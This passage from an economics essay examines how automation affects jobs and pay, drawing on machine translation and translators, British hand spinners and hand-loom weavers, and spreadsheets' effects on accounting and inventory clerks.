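Job advertisements from the same years suggest that little had changed. An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, by the labour-data company Lightcast, describes demand in the countries studied as stable and concludes that machines had not replaced people. In the EU countries, the share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1.4 to 3.6 per cent.

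Both findings can be right, because a vacancy is usually for an ongoing job, while a platform transaction is for a single text. A company will seldom abolish a staff translator's job as soon as the software improves, but a customer with one page to translate decides each time whether to hire a translator. The freelance market therefore reacted first, and vacancy counts up to 2019 were an unreliable guide to what followed.

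### Correction becomes the normal job

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and language models soon joined the older translation services. In a 2024 survey that Frey cites, over 75 per cent of translators feared that generative AI would harm their incomes. Microsoft researchers used 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to rank occupations by how well AI applied to them, and translators and interpreters ranked high. That ranking measures exposure to AI, not what buyers would do.

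Buyers did switch to machine translation. Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* cites a 2024 industry report in which machine translation followed by human correction had become the dominant way of working. Fan (樊, 2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* that companies in China delivered nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks with no human involvement and about 40 per cent as corrected machine output, citing industry figures from Peng Tianyang, dean of a translation school in Beijing. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the correction stage because they are satisfied with the raw output.

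New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the same article. We can't tell from the fall alone how much was due to AI and how much to a weaker freelance market generally, but it is large and fits the platform evidence from 2016.

### Why pay can fall while headcount holds

In what translators call post-editing, an agency runs a text through translation software and pays a freelancer to correct the result. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency used to offer $5 per minute of video but cut the rate to $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour.

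Whether translators can speed up enough depends on the text and on how carefully they check it. Specialist texts need more correction. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* gives the example of mountain-bike parts, whose vocabulary ChatGPT probably wouldn't know. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English, told the Financial Times that thorough correction is "two or three times harder" than translating. In ALPAC's 1966 experiment, correction took as long as translation from scratch, but people were still willing to do it for less per word.

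For example, a translator who produces 300 words an hour at 20 cents a word earns $60 an hour. If correcting machine drafts lets her handle 450 words an hour at 10 cents a word, she earns $45, a quarter less. Each word now takes a third less labour, so if lower prices lead customers to buy 50 per cent more words, agencies need as many hours of work as before and headcount stays the same.

The price can fall further than productivity rises because agencies have many people to choose from. According to the Financial Times, experienced translators often refuse correction work, and less skilled people take their place. Freelancers also have no fixed salary, so when demand weakens, an agency can send them fewer texts at a lower rate without dismissing anyone. Many keep working part-time because they have few better uses for their languages.

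Evidence from Sweden and China fits this picture. Colliander reports a survey by the Swedish union DIK in which 36 per cent of translators said AI had made work harder to get and 46 per cent said it was pushing pay down. A third had changed career or were considering it. In China, the industry's output fell in 2025 while the number of people working in translation rose by 0.9 per cent to 6.867 million, so output per person fell. Peng warns that the output figure leaves out technology companies that now sell AI translation. Including them might reverse the fall in the industry's total, but it would not raise the translators' share.

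Rates quoted by Chinese translators also fell sharply. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four translators, gives rates of 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017 and 150 to 200 yuan or less now. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the earlier figure is for high-end work and the later one is a general rate. The interviews are more useful on newcomers, who used to gain experience on cheap, simple texts. Clients now give these texts to software or offer 30 to 40 yuan per 1,000 characters for checking them, and they reserve the better work for people with years of experience.

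Not everyone in the business is worse off. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) criticises the poorly paid correction work that platforms impose on translators, but it also describes a growing range of technical roles for linguists. A translator who moves into one of these roles may drop out of the official count of translators while staying in the industry.

### Legal, literary and spoken work

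Human translators keep their work longer in law and medicine because mistakes there can have serious consequences. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator quoted by Colliander, checked an AI translation of a French document that had turned "Madame X, épouse Y", meaning Mrs X, married to Y, into a sentence about X marrying Y. A wrong marital status could matter more to a client than the whole translation fee. Most American states also require court interpreters to hold a certificate, so a court cannot just choose the cheapest option. Even in these fields, clients may pay an expert to correct a machine translation instead of translating the text from scratch.

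Literary publishers buy style as well as meaning. ALPAC thought in 1966 that machines were probably unsuitable for literature, and Peng says that no reputable publisher would print a machine's draft directly. But a 2025 essay in Latin American Literature Today argues that translators were too quick to assume that literary work was off-limits to AI. Pressure to cut costs could make publishers accept a lower standard. The essay does not count lost commissions. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview study of 19 professionals in 11 languages, also found translators worried that the tools were encroaching on the human judgement and checking in their work.

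Interpreters have been better protected than translators, though not completely, because they have to respond at once to people who may interrupt, mumble or change the subject. Some of the work is also in person, and sign language involves hands and faces. Huxiu reports that AI subtitles have taken small and medium-sized events from Chinese interpreters and cut orders by at least 20 per cent. The owner of one translation company now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Her trade had already lost much of its business to the pandemic, so AI was not the only cause of the fall in orders.

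### What the official count can show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* counts 73,900 jobs in the United States in 2025, down 5.6 per cent from the 78,300 that a Slator article gives for 2023. O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives 75,300 for 2024. Estimates from different years are not perfectly comparable, but the 2025 count is also 8 per cent below the number the Bureau once projected for 2026.

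The occupation combines interpreters with translators, so growing demand for hospital or sign-language interpreters can hide a fall in written translation. The Financial Times finds that translators' share of American employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, but warns that its data cover only employees and that freelancers have probably done worse. The Bureau's total includes the self-employed, who made up 32 per cent of the occupation in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2025. A rough calculation applying those shares to the totals suggests that the whole decline was among the self-employed, whose number fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200.

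The Bureau's pay figures leave out freelancers, including those whose rates have halved. Median pay for employed interpreters and translators was $60,170 in 2025, 18 per cent above the median for all workers, down from 25 per cent above in 2016. The Financial Times reports that typical translators' pay is now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true, since high earners pull the average well above the median. The Financial Times comparison also leaves out these freelancers.

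Even the total number of jobs is uncertain. *Interpreters and Translators*, a page on Arizona State University's careers site, estimates 82,040, about 8,000 more than the Bureau. That gap is nearly twice the fall in the Bureau's figures between 2023 and 2025. People who translate in the evenings after another job are especially easy to miss, and several of the younger translators Huxiu interviewed now work that way.

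The Bureau projects 75,400 jobs in 2035, a rise of 2 per cent, with about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. It expects demand from a diverse population, the military and users of sign language to support the occupation. It also argues that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. That quality gap protects jobs less than it seems to, because many buyers will accept a worse translation if it is good enough for their purpose and costs almost nothing.

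## Whether lower prices bring more work: spinners and weavers

The third check is whether customers will buy enough extra to make up for the labour that a machine saves. A lower price can bring people more work if they still do part of the work on each unit. When translation became almost free, people translated vastly more words, but software did nearly all the extra work. Cotton shows the check at its best and its worst. Cheap cloth filled the mills with workers, but hundreds of thousands of people who had spun and woven at home lost their living.

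### How much more customers have to buy

Employment equals output multiplied by labour per unit. Suppose a machine cuts labour per unit to a fraction *k* of its old level and the price falls in step. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, customers buy (1/*k*)ᵉ times as much, and employment becomes *k* × (1/*k*)ᵉ times what it was. Halving labour per unit then has these effects:

- at an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and employment rises by about 41 per cent;
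- at an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and employment stays the same;
- at an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much and employment falls by about 29 per cent.

The price seldom falls in proportion to the labour saved, because customers also pay for materials, machines and profit. If labour is half of the cost, halving it cuts the price by only a quarter. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 1.54 times as much, and employment falls by about 23 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep everyone in work. If the employer keeps the whole saving, the price does not fall and half the jobs go. AT&T usually raised its charges after a dial changeover, so this effect could protect few of its operators' jobs.

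*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) gives the costs for cotton cloth. A standard 29-yard piece for printing sold for about 300 pence between 1800 and 1817. The yarn cost 189 pence, which left 111 pence, or 37 per cent, for the weaver and all the manufacturer's other expenses. Even if the weaver had received all 111 pence, a machine that halved the cost of weaving would have cut the price by less than a fifth. To keep the same number of weavers in work, the price elasticity of demand would have had to be about 3.4.

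### Why jobs can grow for a century and then disappear

Buyers may respond strongly to lower prices in one period and hardly at all in another. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains this with a model in which people have many uses for cloth, value them differently, and buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap.

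Suppose cloth has 100 possible uses, worth 1 pence, 2 pence and so on up to 100 pence, and each use takes one length. At a price of 90 pence, people buy 10 lengths. At 50 pence they buy 50, and at 10 pence they buy 90. If the price is proportional to the labour in each length, employment is proportional to price times quantity, which is 900, then 2,500, then 900. So as machines steadily reduce the labour needed per length, employment nearly triples and then falls back to where it started. It peaks at 50 pence, where the elasticity of demand is exactly 1.

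Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of American demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for motor vehicles. In Bessen's model, faster technical progress creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but the speed of progress does not determine whether jobs grow or shrink.

According to Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, using seven or eight power looms instead of a single hand loom. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) reports that the number of factory weavers rose even though labour per yard fell by 98 per cent over the century. Across cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and consumption a hundredfold, which implies that the hours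 of work needed more than tripled.

By the second half of the twentieth century, Americans had most of the cloth they wanted. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. To separate the effect of technology from that of trade, *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) calculates that the mills would have needed 98,000 workers in 2011 without foreign competition. On this estimate, rising productivity and satisfied demand explain 71 per cent of the jobs lost since 1950, but only 35 per cent of those lost after 1995, when American clothing makers, who bought the mills' cloth, were losing out to foreign producers.

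The model closely matches two centuries of data, but Bessen fitted it to those same data, so nobody in 1814 could have used it to predict when the peak would come. People at the time could still ask how many buyers were doing without cloth, or making do with little, because of its price.

Part of the growth in Bessen's employment figures reflects work that moved from households to mills, because he counts wage earners in the industry and leaves out people who made cloth at home. Population growth also created some of the jobs, since he multiplies demand per head by the population. The question of whom to count also arose with the bootmakers, and in British textiles the answer changes the verdict.

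### Hand spinners

Before spinning machines, spinning at home was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people did it around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. He and Vipond had earlier cited one-tenth. Nearly all were women, along with some children. A working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20 per cent of all women and children were spinners.

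*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 around 1795.

With savings this large, even very elastic demand could not have kept the spinners busy. If, for illustration, spinning was 80 per cent of the cost of yarn and raw fibre the rest, the mule of 1780 would have cut the price by about 77 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would then have bought nine times as much yarn, but keeping all the spinners in work required 25 times as much. By 1795 it required 167 times as much, and customers would have bought only 11 times as much, because the cost of the fibre kept the price from falling much further. Actual British imports of raw cotton rose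 about elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, but this boom mostly gave work to people other than the spinners.

By the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs directly created by the new textile machines, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Humphries and Schneider, economic historians writing for the British Academy in 2018, say few hand spinners moved into the mills because there were too few jobs, and those were in the wrong places. Hand spinners lived all over the country, while the first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote areas, and later ones in northern towns. The mills also wanted many women and children but few men, so a family that moved might lose the father's wage. Some early mill owners instead took on orphans from parish workhouses. In the 1790s the mills paid about twice the average for hand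 spinning, but a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk lived too far away to benefit.

To find out what happened to women like her, Schneider compared three sets of local reports. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young toured England and collected information on wages and work. Frederick Eden surveyed the poor in 1797, and in 1834 a royal commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent said women had little or irregular work, and 14 per cent said they had none. The work was seasonal in 19 per cent of the replies, some of which also called it irregular.

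Some places appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, though little in one, and more than 40 per cent of the places had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. Some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

We can't tell from the comparison how much of the damage the machines caused, because grain farms were also hiring fewer people, as Humphries and Schneider point out. The parishes were also answering a commission on poverty and may have stressed their troubles. But spinning had provided work in the months when farms had none, and it had vanished from every matched parish. The claim that the machines did lasting harm to spinners is well supported, even though nobody can say how many became unemployed.

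### What people could see in 1780

Spinners had already attacked machines in the 1770s, most recently in 1779, and in 1780 Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire. One of the cotton spinners' complaints to the inquiry was that poor people owned the small hand-driven machines called jennies, while rich people owned the patent machines in the factories. A booklet published the same year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers.

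A careful reader of these documents could have learned that a machine saved well over nine-tenths of the labour in cotton yarn. Young reported spinning in more than half the places he covered, so the reader would also have known how many households depended on it. The market for cotton was harder to judge. Cotton made up only about 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s, and most people wore wool and linen. Rapid growth was likely from such a small base, but a twenty-five-fold increase in all yarn was unlikely. Wool and flax were harder to spin by machine than cotton, so their spinners had more time. According to Allen, hand spinning of flax lasted until 1825.

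Someone who checked the warning too early would have dismissed it. In 1797, Eden found only a handful of places where women had little work or only seasonal work, though he covered fewer places than Young. In Lancashire, the spinners' protests died down after 1779 because the growing cotton cloth trade soon gave displaced workers other work, usually weaving.

Historians disagree about the spinners' pay. Allen argues that it had risen, which made even crude machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider collected evidence on pay in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* and found no high-wage economy in spinning, a finding they defended in *Wages at the Wheel* (2019). If they are right, low pay did not protect the spinners the way it protected American translators in 1966, because a mule saved so much labour that even very low-paid spinners could not compete.

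### Hand-loom weavers

Machine spinning flooded Britain with cheap yarn, and people still had to weave it by hand. Weavers worked at home on contract for manufacturers, who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. Allen's estimates show how many there were and how the machines caught up with them:

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
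| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1792 | almost none | trials only | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The 200,000 jobs added by 1820 are a clear case of a machine creating work in the next stage of production, though they made up for less than a third of the jobs lost in hand spinning. Weavers' pay rose too. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average about a third more than a labourer, which was 93 per cent more than the earlier ratio would have given them.

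Allen argues that this prosperity made the power loom profitable. Edmund Cartwright had patented one in the 1780s and lost a fortune on it. William Horrocks's 1802 design averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women at lower wages, and used a new machine that prepared the yarn and let one weaver tend two looms. Allen calculates that the loom needed to average only 33 passes a minute to match the price of hand-woven cloth. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have cost 245 pence a piece instead of 300, and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute. Power looms reached that speed only about twenty years later.

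In the 1840s Ulster manufacturers still had linen woven by hand, although cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave it. The main difference from Britain was lower wages. The Famine and emigration then made labour scarcer, and in the 1850s wages rose and power looms spread. A high or rising wage can therefore be a warning of automation, because a machine needs less improvement before it is cheaper than hand labour.

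### Pay fell before the machines took over

Hand-loom weavers' pay had nearly finished falling before power looms became common, so the looms were probably not the main cause. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a series in which a hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings fell 59 per cent, from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while prices changed too little to make up for it. In 1820 power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. These dates only partly fit the usual account, given for example in MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), that weavers' pay collapsed when power looms automated their work.

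Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers grew by 30 per cent over those years. New entrants competed for the same work at piece rates that manufacturers could cut at any time, much as translation agencies do now. After 1820 the power loom became the main pressure. Weekly earnings had dropped to 75 pence by 1830, and by mid-century a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food, averaged over several staples, in 1797–1804, but only 103 pounds in 1818–25.

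The number of weavers hardly changed during this time, and there were still 227,000 in 1832, a quarter of a century after pay began to fall. Most of the men had no factory job to go to, though the historian David Landes thought they were too stubborn to give up their independence for better-paid factory work. Many weavers were used to choosing their own hours and did hate the idea of factory discipline. But all the cotton factories together employed only 126,000 people in 1820, mostly in spinning and about 11,000 in weaving. There were 240,000 hand weavers, and the mills preferred women and children. Other trades offered little escape, since a coal miner's daily wage was about the same in 1822 as in 1800.

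### Did weaving as a whole lose jobs?

Customers bought more cloth as it got cheaper, as the optimists would have expected. Allen assumes that a hand weaver used 300 pounds of yarn a year. Combined with his figures for the share of cloth woven by hand, this implies that British weavers used about 80 million pounds of yarn in 1820 and roughly 360 million in 1845, four and a half times as much.

There were about 251,000 hand and factory weavers in 1820. By 1845 the total had fallen to about 172,000 if each factory weaver minded two looms, or risen to about 285,000 if each minded one. Historians dispute how many looms each weaver minded in the 1830s. The lower estimate leaves out the assistants who helped weavers with two looms, so the true number of jobs probably lies between the two estimates.

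The dispute hardly matters for hand-loom weavers, since three-quarters of them had gone by 1845 on either count. The demand check forecasts how much work an industry will have, but not who will get it. Factory owners gave most of the work to women and young people, at about half of what a hand weaver had earned in 1806. Factory workers' real wages barely rose from about 1820 to 1850. Bessen finds that American weavers' pay rose sharply compared with other workers' in the late nineteenth century, but by then most of the people who had lost their hand looms were dead.

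### What people could see in 1815

Someone judging the weavers' prospects at the end of the Napoleonic wars had better information than the spinners' defenders in 1780. The market was plainly large and growing. Cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16, up from 6 per cent thirty years earlier. There were only about 2,400 power looms, compared with more than 200,000 hand weavers, but engineers were making the looms run faster, and mills with the new yarn-preparing machine could already match the cost of hand weaving on some cloths.

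Rates for weaving muslin, a light cotton cloth, had been falling at Bolton since 1800. Average weekly pay across the whole cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815, although factory workers earned about as much as before. A good forecaster would have predicted that Britain would make far more cloth, that mills would employ many more weavers, and that home weavers would keep losing income and eventually their trade. The timing would have been harder to predict, because pay was visibly falling at least fourteen years before the number of hand weavers began to drop.

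These figures also help to explain the Luddites' machine-breaking, which was at its height in 1812. Power looms then wove about 1 per cent of British cotton cloth, so few Lancashire weavers can have lost their work to them, but the weavers' pay had been falling for years. This fits the view of Mokyr and colleagues that the Lancashire machines were only a convenient target, unlike those in Yorkshire, which did the wool-croppers' own job of finishing cloth.

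### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo at first rejected the idea that machinery could reduce the demand for workers. When the writer John Barton made that argument to him in 1817, Ricardo disagreed by letter, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change".

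Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on poor relief, where he heard how many working people could not live on their wages. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, in a district with many angry weavers. The explanation is plausible but circumstantial, since nobody has found a statement in which Ricardo gives the weavers as his reason. He may instead have come to accept Barton's argument.

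Ricardo's change of mind is also easy to overstate. Mokyr and colleagues interpret his new chapter to mean that higher productivity would eventually increase saving and, with it, demand for workers. On that reading, Ricardo gave up the idea that machines never hurt workers but still believed that the economy recovers. The hand-loom weavers' history is consistent with both parts of this view, because real wages across the economy rose from the 1830s, too late for most of the weavers.

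In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo described the extreme case, in which machinery does all the work that people now do and nobody needs to hire them. Labour per unit is then zero in the formula for employment, so no increase in sales can create a job. Whole occupations have rarely reached that point. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But hand spinners reached it within a lifetime, because the mills' yarn needed no hand spinning, however much of it they sold.

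## Which skills the machine removes: spreadsheets, bookkeepers and accountants

Strong demand can keep an occupation busy without helping the people who already work in it, as happened to the hand-loom weavers. The fourth check is therefore whether a machine takes over the easy part of a job or the expert part, which requires skills that few people have and so pays more.

If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining workers still need all their old skills and spend more of the day using them. Their pay rises, but few outsiders can enter the occupation. If it takes over the expert tasks, employers can hire people with less training, so the occupation may grow while its pay falls.

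### How the model works

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists Autor and Thompson turned this idea into a model of the whole labour market. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and its workers must do all the tasks that machines don't. Some tasks are generic, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers, and almost anyone can do them. The rest need training, and anyone who can do a hard one can also do all the easier ones. In the model, machines take over the trained tasks, starting with the easiest, but never the generic ones.

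Suppose the trained tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty. Let *d* be the hardest task in a job, *m* the hardest task machines can do, and *θ* a number that sets how much generic work jobs contain. The machine's share of the job's tasks is

min(*d*, *m*) / (*d* + *θ*(1 − *d*)).

With *d* at 0.6 and *θ* at 1.5, half of the job is generic. Machines do 25 per cent of the job when *m* reaches 0.3 and 49 per cent when *m* reaches 0.59. Over this range, the job still requires someone who can do its hardest task, so no new people qualify. The worker spends her time on the remaining tasks, produces more, and earns more. When *m* reaches 0.6, the machines' share rises by only one point, to 50 per cent, but machines now do the last task that required training. Anyone can now do the job, so newcomers arrive and pay drops to the unskilled rate.

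Real jobs change less abruptly, but the example is still a reason not to rely on the share of tasks alone or to treat rising pay as proof that a job is safe.

The model's prediction depends on two assumptions that a forecaster would have to verify. The price elasticity of demand must be above 1, and employers must be unable to give a job's easy and hard tasks to different people. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses, which professionals have to claim themselves because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

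### Scoring skill from job descriptions

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the difficulty of thousands of tasks by the words used to describe them. Specialists use a rare word such as "conduit" when a plain explanation would take too long, so a task description full of rare words from one subject probably describes skilled work. Autor and Thompson took each word's frequency from a guide to the vocabulary of American school and college reading, in which "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer than "color". They averaged the word scores in each task, then the task scores in each occupation.

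The task descriptions came from two government sources, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* of 1977 and the O*NET database of 2018. Because the wording had changed, the two economists used a language model to match tasks by meaning. They counted a 1977 task with no match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 as added. For file clerks, for example, operating a keypunch machine was removed and entering data into computer systems was added.

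The score is crude. It puts dental assistants well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Across the whole labour market, though, it accounts for about a third of the differences in pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

Autor and Thompson then compared 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a carpenter and an electrician, its pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations. However, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade was associated with about 5 per cent fewer jobs per decade. Apart from changes in score, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

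The pattern fits the model but would not help much in forecasting what happens to a single occupation. On their own, changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth and 2 per cent in job growth. The data also measure the average difficulty of a job's tasks, whereas pay in the model depends on the hardest task.

In a further test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise score would change if it lost all its routine tasks, the ones computers were most likely to take. Pay rose in the occupations they predicted would become more expert, and fell relative to others in those they predicted would become less expert. They found no effect on employment until they dropped four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines cannot do, but dial exchanges left operators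 with very few. The expertise check is therefore useful only after the task-share check has shown that a substantial job will remain.

### Two kinds of clerk

In their main example, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Without those tasks, they still had to solve problems that required some knowledge of accounts. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Without those tasks, which were the more skilled parts of their job, they were left mostly with counting, weighing and shelving.

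| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employed in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −31% | +175% |
| Typical hourly pay in 1980, after inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

All four changes go in the direction the model predicts, but they are too large for expertise alone to explain. On Autor and Thompson's estimates, inventory clerks would have had to lose about half a standard deviation of expertise every decade for that loss to account for the 175 per cent growth in their numbers. Clerical jobs as a whole gained only about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. Growth in retailing and warehousing probably explains much of the rest.

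The accounting clerks' pay rise is also less striking than it looks. In 1980 women held 88 per cent of jobs in the wider group of financial clerks (Hunt and Hunt, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, 1986). Autor and Thompson's figures imply that pay for all working women rose by about 40 per cent over the period of the clerks' pay rise, about as much as the clerks' own pay. Pay for women with no more than a high school education rose by only about 12 per cent. If employers came to want better-educated clerks, as the model predicts, the fairest comparison is somewhere between these two groups.

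The 39 per cent rise in clerks' average pay between 1980 and 2018 does not show how much a typical clerk's pay grew. Few clerks from 1980 were still in the job by 2018, and average pay also rises when the lowest-paid leave. Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate that effect from pay increases. They also concede that the number of clerks may have fallen because businesses had all the bookkeeping they wanted, rather than because few people were qualified to do it.

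### What the spreadsheet made instant

A spreadsheet was once a sheet of ledger paper, with a row for each kind of income or expense and a column for each month. Its totals went into larger sheets. When a number changed, someone had to erase and recalculate every total that depended on it. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, recalled that one change could take a day (Goldstein, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, 2015 radio report).

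Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of doing spreadsheets on a computer in 1978 and wrote a program called VisiCalc with his friend Bob Frankston. It went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. A more powerful rival, Lotus 1-2-3, overtook it within a few years. Levy (1984), a journalist who interviewed early users, expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs that year.

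One of those users was Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. Before he used a spreadsheet, if a client asked what would happen if an interest rate went from 15 to 18 per cent, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet with a hand calculator, and an employee checked the figures. The spreadsheet cut work that had taken him 20 hours to 15 minutes. He would have needed to do 80 times as many calculations to fill the same hours.

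People started asking for many more calculations. Sneider built a model of a $12 million artificial-turf factory to show a client the effect of a new production line, a different mortgage rate or higher wages. An aide to a congressional committee could test what would happen if the army ordered fewer tanks. Managers who had received figures every quarter could get them weekly or daily. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to "run the numbers".

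Recalculating had been the daily work of many clerks, but for accountants it was a chore they had to finish before they could give advice. Managers also took over some of this work. The finance chief of Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, borrowed an Apple computer for a weekend and produced figures that his own experts had struggled to give him. He did work he would otherwise have delegated, much as telephone callers did when they began to dial their own calls.

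Accountants lost a prized skill too. Good auditors were once known for quickly adding up a trial balance, the list of all the balances in a firm's books. In CFO Brew's *The death of accounting has been greatly exaggerated* (2025), a former auditor says this speed had mostly stopped mattering by the time he entered the profession, because auditors loaded the figures into Excel or other software. They still had the harder job of judging whether the figures were right.

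### Forecasts from the 1980s

Levy found at the time that spreadsheets had raised accountants' standing, which is evidence against the claim in the 2026 newsletter Behind the CMO that VisiCalc "was supposed to end accounting". In the mid-1980s the managing director of Westpac, an Australian bank, did warn that a bank manager who could not use a spreadsheet had little future (Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers), but he was talking about people who failed to learn the tool, not about the occupation.

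The worry was mostly about clerks. In 1982 staff at the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that forecasters disagreed about whether microelectronics would create or destroy jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks to rise by 17.3 per cent between 1982 and 1995, from 1.61 million to 1.89 million. In Hunt and Hunt's breakdown of this projection, general economic growth would add about 453,000 jobs and faster growth in certain industries 47,000, while employers' need for fewer bookkeepers relative to other staff would remove 220,000.

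The Bureau therefore expected office technology and other changes to reduce the need for bookkeepers, but it expected growth to outweigh these changes. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin were gloomier, predicting that clerical employment would fall by 1.4 per cent over the same years while total employment rose by 34 per cent. They included bookkeepers in a group of other clerks, for which they predicted growth of 1.7 per cent. Hunt and Hunt objected that the model allowed only computers to raise productivity, so it forecast an implausible boom in farm jobs.

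By 1986 the number of bookkeepers had been flat for several years. Hunt and Hunt thought accounting programs on small computers were a plausible reason, but warned that employment totals alone were seldom enough to identify a technology's effect, particularly so soon after the deep recession of 1981–82.

The Bureau expected stock clerks to grow by 18.9 per cent, almost the same rate as bookkeepers. We cannot use the 2018 census count to judge a forecast that ended in 1995, especially as the two sources define the occupations differently. But a forecaster who had also compared the skills left in each job would have had reason to expect employment in the two occupations to diverge.

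### Where the 400,000 and 600,000 come from

Articles on automation often repeat that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. The newsletter Behind the CMO credits the figures to "Tim Harford, on BLS data". Harford, an economics writer, used them in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, but he credited the podcast Planet Money and named no dataset. They likely come from a programme about spreadsheets. WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017), a radio station's page for a repeat, dates that programme to 2015. The newsletter presents the figures as current, but they are probably more than ten years out of date.

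Autor and Thompson's census counts broadly support the podcast's figure of 400,000 fewer clerks. They show a somewhat larger fall, of about 510,000, between 1980 and 2018.

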